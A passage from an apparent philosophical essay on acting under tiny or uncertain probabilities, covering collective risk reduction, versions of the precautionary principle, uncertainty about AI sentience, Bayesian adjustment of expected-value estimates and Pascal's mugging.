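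The total also helps show where the small number comes from. If 100,000 people together reduce a risk by one percentage point, each person's share is one in 10 million. Someone who doubts that figure can ask what the 100,000 people are doing and whether similar efforts have reduced other risks, and might conclude that the true reduction is a tenth of a point, or nothing. The mugger's victim can't check one in a quadrillion this way because it isn't a share of any total.

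### When the average misleads

An average share can differ greatly from what one more person would add. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally. *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, describes one of her examples, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many defences against it, each cheap to launch but with very little chance of working.

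Suppose the asteroid will certainly hit unless somebody stops it, and a million people each have an interceptor with a 1 in 200,000 chance of success. If everyone launches, the chance that at least one interceptor succeeds is 99.3%. But if everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, nobody launches and the asteroid hits. Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities should consider what they could achieve together, because otherwise they will all die even though each of them followed the rule correctly.

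With 8 billion lives at stake, the average interceptor saves about 7,900 lives in expectation. The last person to decide, knowing that everyone else has launched, saves only about 270 in expectation, because their interceptor matters only if all the others miss. That is still an excellent reason to launch. One person's contribution can also grow as others join. If a campaign needs 50,000 supporters before a government will listen, one more person may add almost nothing when there are 100 supporters and a great deal when there are 49,999.

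A commenter on the digest questions why the collective probability should matter to an individual, who can choose whether to launch one interceptor but not what everyone else does. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare, should therefore compare the results of launching and not launching. Kosonen considers some possible answers. One is that rule utilitarians follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them, and the results would be terrible if everyone ignored their interceptor.

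The comment is right about a utilitarian who judges each act separately, but that person doesn't need the collective probability. Expected value already favours launching, since 270 lives are worth far more than the cost of a launch. Only people who have decided to ignore small chances need the collective probability, because they would otherwise not launch. For everyone else, it is useful mainly as evidence about how much one person is likely to add.

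### Why individuals and governments may need different answers

"The risk is 10%" is a better reply when the question is what a government should do. A government can pass laws, fund thousands of researchers and negotiate with other countries, so it can often make a likely disaster noticeably less likely. The reply still assumes that some policy would do this, which is reasonable for many disasters. It is far more doubtful that one person choosing a career can make a noticeable difference. That person also needs to know how much they would add and what else they could do with their time.

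Individuals and governments may have different alternatives even when they agree on the probabilities. The digest of Kosonen's paper gives a deliberately cautious estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. A $10,000 donation would therefore save 0.8 of a life, whereas Kosonen estimates that the same donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, would save about 2.5. On these numbers, the donor should fund bednets unless future people count too. Kosonen does count them, and calculates that AI safety is the better use of the money if humanity lasts another 265 years.

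An American regulator who values a statistical life at $9 million would consider the same $1 billion programme a bargain. Even if the regulator counted only the 340 million Americans, the programme would save 3,400 lives in expectation, at about $294,000 each. So the donor can reasonably decline to fund part of a programme that the government should fund in full. A researcher with rare skills might reasonably join it, because they could contribute much more than $10,000 would.

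Governments can make the stranger's mistake too, if they justify a programme by how likely the disaster is without asking whether the programme would work. Suppose the dam had a 90% chance of failing, and the only available repair cost $2 million and removed a millionth of the risk. The repair would reduce the expected loss by only $900, so the owner should spend the money on moving people out of the valley instead.

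## When a possibility is a reason for precaution

The dam's engineers can at least give a range for the chance of failure. With a new technology, even that may be impossible, so people argue from what the technology *could* do. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examines such arguments in the early debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of molecule-scale devices. Critics warned of implants that control people's minds and self-replicating machines that replace humanity. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and tiny devices that clear blocked arteries. Nobody knew whether any of these devices would work, and each side was more aware of the uncertainty in the other's predictions than in its own.

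### Mere possibility arguments

Hansson calls such reasoning a "mere possibility argument". In the negative version, A can lead to B and B should not happen, so nobody should do A. In the positive version, people should do A because it can lead to something good.

Sometimes a speaker can say how likely a harm is, not just that it can happen. A smoker who is told that cigarettes can kill might answer that newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk. That answer fails once the speaker adds that about half of smokers die early because of smoking.

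An argument for precaution may be good even without specific evidence of danger. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no particular reason to think so, but he should still put it down. He loses nothing by doing so, and it carries no comparable danger, so almost any probability that the pistol is loaded is reason enough. Stopping research on nanodevices that carry drugs to diseased organs is different. The devices might prove toxic after years of use, but stopping the research might deprive patients of better treatments.

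The main problem with these arguments is that anyone can invent an unlimited number of them. Almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in war, and so might doing nothing. Hansson recommends leaving such a possibility out unless there is some reason to think it more credible for one option than another. He also warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has mentioned, and against picking the ones that support a view one already holds.

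### Two tests, and a robot the size of an insect

Hansson's procedure consists of two searches for a counterargument. One of them, the test of alternative effects, is a search for an opposite effect of the same action. If action A might also lead to a good result that is no less plausible than the bad result B, and at least as important, the argument against A fails. "No less plausible" includes cases in which nobody can tell which result is more plausible. If the two results are equally important, they cancel out and give no reason for or against A.

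A possible harm B is no reason to avoid an action A if B, or something just as bad, is equally plausible without A. Hansson applies this test, the test of alternative causes, to the fear of a "nano divide" between people who have nanotechnology and people who don't. Any useful new technology could create such a divide, including one funded in place of nanotechnology. The test also applies to promised benefits. Enthusiasts said nanotechnology would provide cheap desalination, but unless there is a credible outline of how it would do so, biotechnology might be just as likely to provide it.

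One of Hansson's examples shows how the procedure works over several rounds. A critic argues that nanotechnology could produce flying robots the size of insects, which armies could use for attacks. The first test suggests that the same robots could gather intelligence, which might prevent wars if rival countries are less likely to fight when they have reliable information about each other. The critic answers that terrorists could use the robots too. The reply is that surveillance with the robots would make it much harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't decide who wins, because his aim is to make both sides state their assumptions.

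The second test narrows the critic's argument. Armies can already attack from the air without nanotechnology, so the critic can't use air attacks in general as an objection to it. Attacks by machines too small to notice do depend on miniaturisation, so the critic can still warn about those.

The first test may also be less evenly balanced than it looks. The robots can do harm only if somebody builds them and wants to use them as weapons. They can prevent a war only if both rivals have them, believe what they report and become less hostile as a result. The second story requires more steps, which is a reason, though not a strong one, to find it less plausible.

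These tests can only rule out arguments. A possibility that passes them may still have nothing in its favour except that nobody has thought of a good objection to it.

### Signs that a possibility is real

A real possibility is one with enough evidence, or a well enough understood mechanism, to count in a decision. In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) lists questions that help identify one. Do scientists understand the mechanism? Do independent lines of evidence point to the same outcome? How much do experts agree, and how good are their reasons? Has anything similar happened before? Should people expect surprises from this kind of system?

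The possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet is a good reason for precaution. Scientists expect melting land ice to contribute a great deal to rising seas, and a collapse could eventually add about 3.3 metres. It would probably be irreversible after a certain point, but nobody knows exactly where that point is or how fast the ice will melt. By contrast, the fear that 5G networks damage people's health seems to have no credible scientific basis. Such damage would be very serious because so many people use phones, but its seriousness isn't evidence that it will happen.

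Hansson suggests three further signs that a poorly understood danger deserves attention: the activity is new, its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and it disturbs a complex system that is in balance. These signs indicate how bad a surprise could be more than how likely one is, so they are better reasons to investigate the activity than to ban it.

A real possibility can be improbable. An asteroid is very unlikely to devastate the planet this century, but astronomers know how it would happen and have counted many of the asteroids. Writers on precaution often use the legal phrase *de minimis* both for ignoring risks that experts know to be tiny and for ignoring risks that lack good evidence. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, give an example of the first kind, a 1 in 19 billion lifetime risk of cancer from certain food additives. If all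 340 million Americans ate such an additive, the expected number of cancers would be about 0.02. Regulators can ignore that risk because they have a good estimate of it and the estimate is tiny. The fear of 5G belongs to the second kind, which regulators can ignore because nobody has given them evidence from which to estimate a risk.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Governments often have to decide about a danger while the evidence is incomplete, and many invoke the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection against unproven harms. The principle is attractive partly because of past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where proof of a link to lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage.

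The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference produced in 1992. When there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, it bars governments from citing a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective measures. This wording doesn't require governments to act on every such threat.

Some critics think Principle 15 is too weak to matter. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see it as more than a truism, because no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before recommending a cost-effective measure against serious damage. Sunstein objects that everybody already complies with it. But opponents of regulation have repeatedly cited the lack of conclusive proof as a reason to do nothing, which is a good answer to Sunstein. It doesn't refute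 Stefánsson, but even a truism is worth writing into a treaty if governments keep ignoring it.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration fits well with a threshold argument. Under it, an unresolved probability is not a reason for governments to wait. Someone still has to show that the threat exists, that the damage would be serious and that the measure is worth its cost.

The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on it at a conference. When an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", they wrote, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The statement does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

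Interpretations differ on how much further it goes. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) read it as saying that the mere possibility of severe damage is enough reason for precaution, however unlikely the damage and whatever the cost of the precaution. On that reading, it is a stakes-only argument. Hopster suggests a milder reading, on which regulators may accept weaker evidence than scientists normally would, as long as it meets some minimum. The wording slightly favors Hopster's reading, because if "some" relationships are "not fully" established, there is presumably at least partial evidence for a link. But the statement doesn't say what counts as a threat and sets no limit on cost, so it is easy to use in the stronger way.

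Other versions leave less room for interpretation. In 2003, Martin Peterson formulated a rule that excludes any option with a probability above zero of an outcome worse than some fixed level. An option with a one in a trillion chance of disaster is then as unacceptable as one with a 50% chance. The philosopher Simon Caney makes a similar argument about climate change and human rights. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him, people must treat a plausible violation of rights as certain if they can avoid it without endangering their own rights. This resembles the one percent doctrine, except that the threshold is plausibility instead of a 1% chance.

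The best argument for such strictness is about consent. Petrenko and McArthur, whose work Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss, point out that people may play Russian roulette with their own lives if they think it worthwhile. It is unacceptable to play it with someone else's life without their consent, even if the chance of killing them is one in many millions, and no matter how much anyone would gain.

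The example is convincing, but most people would also refuse because of what doing so would show about the person holding the gun. Someone driving to work imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it. If no benefit could justify such a risk, it would be wrong to drive even an ambulance. Lack of consent is a good reason to demand larger benefits or better safeguards, but it can't make every chance of death unacceptable.

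### A rule that forbids every option

Sunstein's main objection to the strong version is that it forbids everything. He takes it to demand regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, "even if the supporting evidence remains speculative". But regulation also carries possible risks. Banning a pesticide might prevent poisonings but spread malaria in poor countries. Restricting nuclear power or genetically modified crops might leave future generations short of energy or food. A government that followed the strong principle could neither allow the pesticide nor ban it, and Peterson's 2003 rule would exclude every option.

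If a mere possibility is enough to forbid an action, a different mere possibility will usually be enough to forbid the alternative. The problem of rival gods therefore also arises for regulations, as Hansson's tests would lead one to expect.

Alan Randall, an economist who defends a version of the precautionary principle, replies that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. The objection assumes that any risk triggers the principle, whereas most official versions mention serious harm. It also assumes that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal, and case studies of past regulation suggest that they usually aren't.

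Randall's reply to the objection works only for moderate precautionary principles. It depends on the risks being unequal, and the only way to find that out is to compare how likely and how bad they are. Anyone who makes that comparison has given up the strong principle, which holds that the mere possibility of severe harm is enough to justify precaution.

### Three repairs

One solution is to require a minimum of evidence. UNESCO's version of the precautionary principle applies only to morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". Hopster adds that a regulator must first decide whether there are good grounds for taking the threat seriously, and only then may accept weaker evidence because the harm would be severe. Fears about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might pass the first step, but fears about 5G would not, so the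 regulator would not go on to consider the size of the supposed harm.

Another way to repair the precautionary principle is to require precautions in proportion to the threat. The philosopher Daniel Steel divides this into two conditions, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the first condition. To set the standard of evidence, Steel proposes deciding what harm to prevent and then using the least demanding standard that still gives consistent advice.

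Suppose a few suggestive studies indicate that a pesticide poisons people, while the claim that banning it would spread malaria is pure speculation. If speculation were enough, the precautionary principle would both require and forbid the ban. Raising the standard to "a few suggestive studies" removes the contradiction, and the principle recommends the ban. This is clever because it sets a standard without using a probability, but it works only when one danger has better evidence than the other. If there were equally strong evidence that the ban would cause thousands of malaria deaths, no standard would favor one danger over the other, and the government would have to compare the number of deaths on each side.

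The third repair limits the principle to special kinds of harm. Sunstein criticizes the strong version but has proposed two narrower principles. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something now to keep the option of preventing it later.

For example, suppose draining a marsh would be worth $1 million, but the marsh may contain the last population of a plant whose loss would cost $10 million. A survey would settle the question for $200,000. If p is the probability that the plant is there, the three choices have these expected values in millions of dollars:

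| Choice | Expected value | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 1 − 10p | below about 2% |
| Survey, and drain only if the plant is absent | (1 − p) − 0.2 | between about 2% and 80% |
| Never drain | 0 | above 80% |

Biologists who disagree about whether the probability that the plant grows in the marsh is 5% or 60% can still agree to do the survey. The survey is valuable because it can provide the missing information. It would be much less valuable if it could not detect the plant, or if the marsh were about to dry out anyway.

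The other proposal, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), is to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. Although this advice mentions only possibility, Sunstein's reasons for it don't rest on the stakes alone. He says that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, which is a reason to multiply the loss by its probability more carefully. He also says that politicians may delay without justification when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Finally, he distinguishes risk from uncertainty, in which regulators may not have a probability to multiply.

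### Adding up the risks below a threshold

A threshold for evidence or probability can cause problems when a government makes many decisions. Stefánsson proves two results about versions of the precautionary principle that allow some trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. The results apply to governments that can say which outcomes are more likely than others, even without exact probabilities.

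His first result concerns a principle that ignores small differences in the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a government ignores any increase below 1 in 10,000. It could adopt a series of 2,000 policies, each slightly more profitable than the one before and each adding 1 in 20,000 to the chance of a catastrophe. The principle ranks each policy above the one before it, but ranks the first above the last because the last is 10 percentage points more dangerous. Stefánsson shows that, given some technical conditions, such a principle leads to circular preferences.

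The second result concerns a principle of ignoring the chance of a catastrophe when it is below some limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a regulator would approve a product that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. After approving twenty such products, the regulator has accepted a total chance of about 1 in 500, which is above the limit even though the principle allowed each approval. Stefánsson concludes that a regulator using this principle would have to assess together every policy it will ever consider, which is impossible.

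Defenders of the principle could accept this and review their decisions in batches, as many regulators do when they set a total limit for pollution. Another solution is to compare each product's expected loss with its benefits. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $100 million, and the regulator should approve the product only if its benefits exceed that. This requires a rough probability, which advocates of precaution often say they don't have.

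### Setting the threshold without a probability

Requiring a minimum of evidence may seem impossible when nobody knows the probability. For example, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle tells people to choose the option with the best worst case. It applies only when information about probabilities is missing or very unreliable, but it considers only "realistic" outcomes. It seems that people who know nothing about how likely an outcome is can't know whether it is realistic.

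Hopster answers that in such cases the probabilities are unclear rather than absent. Any evidence that an outcome is realistic also supports some rough probability. For instance, scientists might put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at between 1% and 18% (Hopster's invented figures). This argument is persuasive, and it makes the precautionary principle easier to compare with a threshold argument, since both then start from an uncertain probability.

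Hopster's approach and a threshold argument can still lead to different decisions when the probability is a range. If the evidence allows anything from 0.001% to 10%, Hopster would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as the realistic worst case and plan for that. A threshold argument for the $2 million dam repair would fail, because the bottom of the range is far below 0.4%. Awkwardly, planning for the top of the range means that weak evidence can justify more precaution than strong evidence. A careful study that narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 0.3% would remove the case for the repair, but a careless one that left the top at 10% would not. Hopster's defence is that the whole range must be realistic on scientific grounds, so its strength depends on how strictly people apply that condition.

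Carter and Peterson raise two further puzzles. The first is whether the standard of evidence should depend on the stakes. If it shouldn't, it is hard to explain why a possible global catastrophe deserves a response on weaker evidence than a possible traffic jam. But if it should, somebody has to decide whose stakes count. The extinction of a salmon species in Alaska is a severe loss to an environmental agency but not to a company that wants to build there. Lowering the standard whenever *anyone* considers the harm severe would justify almost any restriction. Carter and Peterson also reject averaging everyone's interests, because the agency will always exaggerate the harm and the company will always play it down.

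This is a real political problem, but it isn't unique to precaution. Larger harms justify action on weaker evidence because they lower the probability at which precaution is worthwhile. The calculation should include everyone's losses from the harm and all the costs of precaution, including the company's. Exaggerating either figure distorts the result, as it would in any cost-benefit analysis, and the remedy is to check the figures rather than average people's claims.

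The second puzzle concerns doubts about a probability. Suppose experts estimate that a substance has a one in a billion chance of causing cancer, but there is only a 1% chance that their estimate is correct. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 in 100 billion, but doubting the experts clearly doesn't make the substance safer. The alternative is to set separate limits for the probability and for confidence in it. But then a tiny loss of confidence could make an acceptable risk unacceptable, even if the estimated probability fell by much more at the same time.

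Hopster argues that multiplying is correct as long as people keep the outcome fixed at the realistic worst case. If scientists doubt a prediction that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century, the sea might rise by more, so the doubt is a reason for caution. If two metres is already the worst that could realistically happen, doubts about the evidence for it make it less of a threat. This works for the sea-level example but doesn't solve the original puzzle, where the outcome is always cancer and the worry is that its probability might be higher than the experts think.

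The multiplication goes wrong because it leaves out what happens if the experts are mistaken. Suppose that in that case, the chance of cancer would be 1 in 10,000. The overall probability is then

(0.01 × 1 in a billion) + (0.99 × 1 in 10,000),

or about 1 in 10,000. Doubting a reassuring estimate has made the risk 100,000 times larger. The same calculation reduces an alarming estimate. If an unreliable model predicts a 10% chance of disaster, has a 1% chance of being right, and the risk would otherwise be one in a million, the overall probability is about 0.1%. Doubt moves the estimate towards what people would have believed without it. This removes the need for two separate limits, but somebody must still estimate the risk in case the experts are wrong, perhaps from how similar substances have turned out.

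### When the evidence is itself in dispute

That estimate is especially hard to make if researchers disagree about what counts as evidence. The philosopher Tom McClelland makes this argument about conscious machines in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026), which starts from a dilemma. If some AI systems are sentient, meaning they have experiences that feel good or bad, ignoring their welfare could cause suffering on an enormous scale. If they aren't, protecting them wastes resources that could help people and animals.

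A common response is to take inexpensive precautions once the probability that a system is sentient reaches a certain threshold. The philosopher Jonathan Birch prefers not to give a number and asks instead whether it would be "irresponsible to ignore" the chance. McClelland objects that nobody can tell which systems reach the threshold. Researchers disagree about which features are signs of consciousness, how much weight to give each, and whether they are evidence of consciousness in a machine. Some think that only living things can be conscious. Any estimate will therefore have a wide margin of error, and if the threshold lies within that margin, people can't be confident about whether to take precautions, even though the threshold was meant to help them decide under uncertainty. McClelland doubts that research will narrow the margin soon, because science has made so little progress in explaining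 why anything is conscious.

One reply is that a wide range of probability estimates doesn't affect the decision if the whole range is on the same side of the threshold above which a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a harm worth 1,000. The threshold is then 0.2%, so researchers whose estimates range from 1% to 50% should all support the precaution. The principle that McClelland criticises recommends only cheap measures, which have the lowest thresholds.

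This reply is partly right, but someone who thinks consciousness requires biology may put the probability close to zero, too low to justify even a cheap measure. People who are unsure which theory is true can give each one some weight. If they give 10% to a theory on which a system has a 10% chance of being sentient, and the other theories rule sentience out, the overall probability is 1%. McClelland could ask why the weight should be 10% rather than 0.1%, and there is no very good answer. His objection is therefore much stronger against expensive precautions than against those that cost almost nothing, because the probability needed to justify an expensive precaution is more likely to fall within the disputed range.

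Another reply draws on Hopster's remark that a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. Nobody needs a precise threshold to decide that a pocket calculator requires no protection. But this doesn't help with the unclear cases, which are the ones people argue about.

McClelland proposes asking instead whether a system has "valenced" states, which would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. Sentience requires both consciousness and valenced states, so a system without valenced states can't be sentient and needs no precautions. Researchers can study these states without settling whether the system is conscious. Biologists can similarly conclude that sharks don't experience colour, whether or not sharks are conscious, because their eyes can't distinguish colours. McClelland admits that this doesn't rescue the precautionary principle. If a system probably does have valenced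 states, people must either protect it, whatever they must give up to do so, or go back to asking how likely it is to be conscious. He therefore prefers that developers avoid building systems with valenced states.

The question about valence is probably easier to research, but researchers still may not answer it before developers have to decide. McClelland cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues that found "functional emotions" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. He says it is unclear whether such findings show valenced states, because a model might only have learned to respond as if it had them.

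Avoiding valenced states may also mean giving up the benefits of advanced AI, which McClelland acknowledges might require such states. He leaves it to critics to show that it does. But whoever has the burden of proof, a developer choosing between two designs needs at least a rough idea of what would be lost by avoiding these states. If the loss were large, the developer would have to ask how likely the system is to be conscious, which is the question the strategy was meant to avoid.

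## How far to trust a rough estimate

People who need a probability but have little evidence often produce a number anyway, perhaps by multiplying several guesses. That number shouldn't go straight into the threshold formula, even if whoever made it was honest and as likely to err high as low. A rough estimate is probably too high when the estimated benefit is spectacular, and too low when the estimated risk is minuscule. What people knew before they saw the estimate is also evidence, and it should count for more when the estimate is weak.

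### Adjusting for what is usually true

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for such an adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples compares a new restaurant, with three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one, with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. The website BeerAdvocate deals with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score

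(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97,

while the older one would score 4.70.

A prior is the belief someone holds before seeing new evidence, and Bayesian updating combines the two. Karnofsky thinks donors should treat estimates of a charity's value as BeerAdvocate treats reviews. In his model, the true values of different actions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and so do the errors in the estimates. The adjusted value is then an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, a measure of spread.

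Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an action is worth X, but so roughly that the error has a standard deviation of X as well. The prior's weight is 1 and the estimate's weight is 1/X², so the adjusted value is

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²)/(1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²).

| Estimate, X | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 |

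Above X = 1, a larger claim is worth less. This implies that a mugger who threatens a hundred people should get less attention than one who threatens a single person, and Karnofsky agrees. He contrasts this with a donor who thinks it is cautious to allow a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless. When X is a million, the donor still values the action at 0.0001X, or 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives a millionth.

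The formula has this effect only because the error grows as fast as the estimate. If the error has a standard deviation of s, the adjusted value is X/(1 + s²). With s fixed at 1, that is X/2, and the mugger once again gains by raising his offer. Karnofsky's formula therefore suits a claim so poorly supported that the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate, but not a large figure that someone has measured carefully. Karnofsky also trusts a conclusion more when several unrelated lines of analysis support it. A single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 adjusts to about 0.1. A hundred such estimates, if independent and averaging 10, have a combined error of 1 and adjust to 5.

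### The optimizer's curse

When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimates are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes the estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With a hundred such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.5.

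The same thing can happen to an authority that looks after a hundred dams. Suppose each has a 0.3% chance of failure, just below the 0.4% at which a $2 million repair is worth its cost. The inspectors' estimates are right on average, but half are 0.1% and half are 0.5%. If the authority repairs every dam with an estimate above the threshold, it will spend $100 million on fifty repairs worth only $75 million. This happens even though nobody has exaggerated, because the authority has selected the dams whose estimates were too high.

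Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods as a form of "disciplined skepticism". The authority should move each estimate towards the average for all its dams. If the estimates differ only because the inspectors make mistakes, it should move them all to 0.3% and repair nothing. If some dams really are in worse condition, it should move the estimates less. People who compare many possible disasters and worry most about the one with the largest expected loss need a similar correction, but they don't have a hundred similar disasters to average.

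### How much depends on the prior

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013), a reply to Karnofsky, is mainly about the choice of prior. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which paid for the reply, is a charity that works on such risks from AI, so it had an interest in the answer.

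Kaas accepts the basic logic. Suppose a donation has a 50% chance of producing a benefit of 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a benefit of 100. The modest benefit contributes 0.5 to the expected value and the large one only 0.01. Then an analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random, reports a benefit of 100. This report is four times as likely if the benefit is 100 as it is if the benefit is 1, but the modest benefit still contributes more than twelve times as much to the expected value as the large one.

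One of Kaas's objections is that a reader who lowers a figure because it seems too good to be true counts the prior twice if the analyst has already lowered it for the same reason. This is a useful warning, but it does little to support a mugger's claim, because the mugger has made no such adjustment.

Kaas mainly objects that a normal prior is far too confident. It makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10^22 times less likely than the mean. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman, who observes that vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending on saving lives in rich countries. Under a normal prior, even a result four standard deviations above the mean should turn up only once in tens of thousands of cases.

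Shulman also derives from such a prior the absurd conclusion that humanity almost certainly has no long future. If humanity had a good chance of one, some ways of protecting it would be enormously valuable, and the prior all but rules out enormously valuable actions. The conclusion is absurd because assuming that the value of charities follows a bell curve can't be a good reason to expect extinction.

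Karnofsky answered this kind of criticism by saying that the exact curve doesn't matter and that the crucial question is whether the prior chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. To see how much depends on this, suppose an action claimed to be worth X is worth either X or nothing, and the evidence for the claim is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true. The first row of the table shows the results of Karnofsky's original formula, and the other rows show the action's expected value under three different priors.

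| Prior | X = 100 | X = 10,000 | X = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with an error of X | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance of 1/X^1.5 that the claim is true | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of 1/X | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of 1/√X | 53 | 917 | 9,911 |

When a claim is extreme and the evidence for it is weak, the prior determines the estimate. Given the same evidence, the estimated value of an action said to achieve a million units is almost nothing in the first row of the table and nearly 10,000 units in the last.

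Some evidence about the prior exists, but only for ordinary claims. David Barry, in a comment on GiveWell's post, takes an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and supposes that this figure describes the best 5% of charities in the field. If the middle 95% of charities in the field differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the figure is about $4,500. A commenter on *how much do you believe your results* adds that large adjustments make sense only when the errors are about as large as the real differences between projects, which is seldom true if a few projects are vastly better than the rest. Researchers can measure those differences for health programmes, but nobody has a record of actions that saved quadrillions of lives.

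Evidence can overcome a low prior. Kaas points out that the odds against meeting a particular acquaintance in a foreign country may be billions to one, yet people believe it as soon as they see the person's face. Karnofsky replied to Kaas with a similar example, in which someone draws a whole number at random between 1 and 10^100 and announces it. A listener should believe the announcement, despite having given that number almost no chance beforehand. The mugger's announcement is weaker evidence because he has a reason to name a large number whether or not his claim is true.

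Karnofsky also said that he agreed with Kaas's title. He thinks Bayesian adjustment defeats the case for an existential risk charity only if that case gives no strong reason to think the charity can make a difference and relies on the claim that even a tiny chance of success would be enough. He also doubted that the gap between existential risk charities and others is as large as it looks, because helping people now might also indirectly improve the distant future. He and Kaas still disagreed about how strong the case for a charity must be, but Karnofsky's objection applies to stakes-only arguments and not to a threshold argument with good evidence for its probability.

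### A penalty on claims of vast influence

Robin Hanson answers the mugger by arguing that hardly anyone can control the fate of a vast number of others, which is a reason to choose a steep prior. Kaas develops the idea by supposing that people who don't yet know anything about their place in the universe should expect to decide the fate of one person on average. The chance of deciding the fate of N or more people can then be at most 1/N, because a larger chance would by itself push the average above one. If the mugger promises to affect ten times as many people, the limit is therefore ten times lower.

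The penalty is attractive because it comes from a fact about influence rather than a wish to avoid paying muggers, but it can be too strong. Kaas imagines a coin that always lands heads if a claim is true and is otherwise fair. Fifty heads in a row would overcome a penalty of one in a quadrillion. For a claim about 3^^^^3 people, nobody could live long enough to see enough heads, so no realistic amount of evidence could persuade someone who applied the penalty strictly.

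The penalty also applies to claims that have nothing to do with muggers. If humanity could spread through the galaxy, the people alive beforehand might influence an enormous number of later lives. By Hanson's reasoning, this is evidence that they are mistaken about their position. The possibilities Kaas lists include that they live in a simulation, or in a universe where colonising other stars is impossible. Many readers will doubt that the penalty is correct, because it would be odd to settle questions about space travel by counting how many people it would affect.

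If there is even a little doubt about the penalty, it can't guarantee that a large enough promise will fail. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the penalty is right, and without it would give the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of telling the truth. The remaining 1% leaves a chance of at least 1 in a quintillion, however many lives the mugger promises. If he promises 10 quintillion lives, his offer is worth at least ten lives in expectation. The penalty is still a good reason to demand much more evidence for larger claims.

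### Correcting a probability that seems too low

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue, in which Pascal gives away his wallet. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to plan for his own errors. They imagine two equally common kinds of mugger. One kind has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being honest, and the other has a 1 in 100 quintillion chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so whatever he guesses, the average chance of honesty is about 1 in 20 quadrillion.

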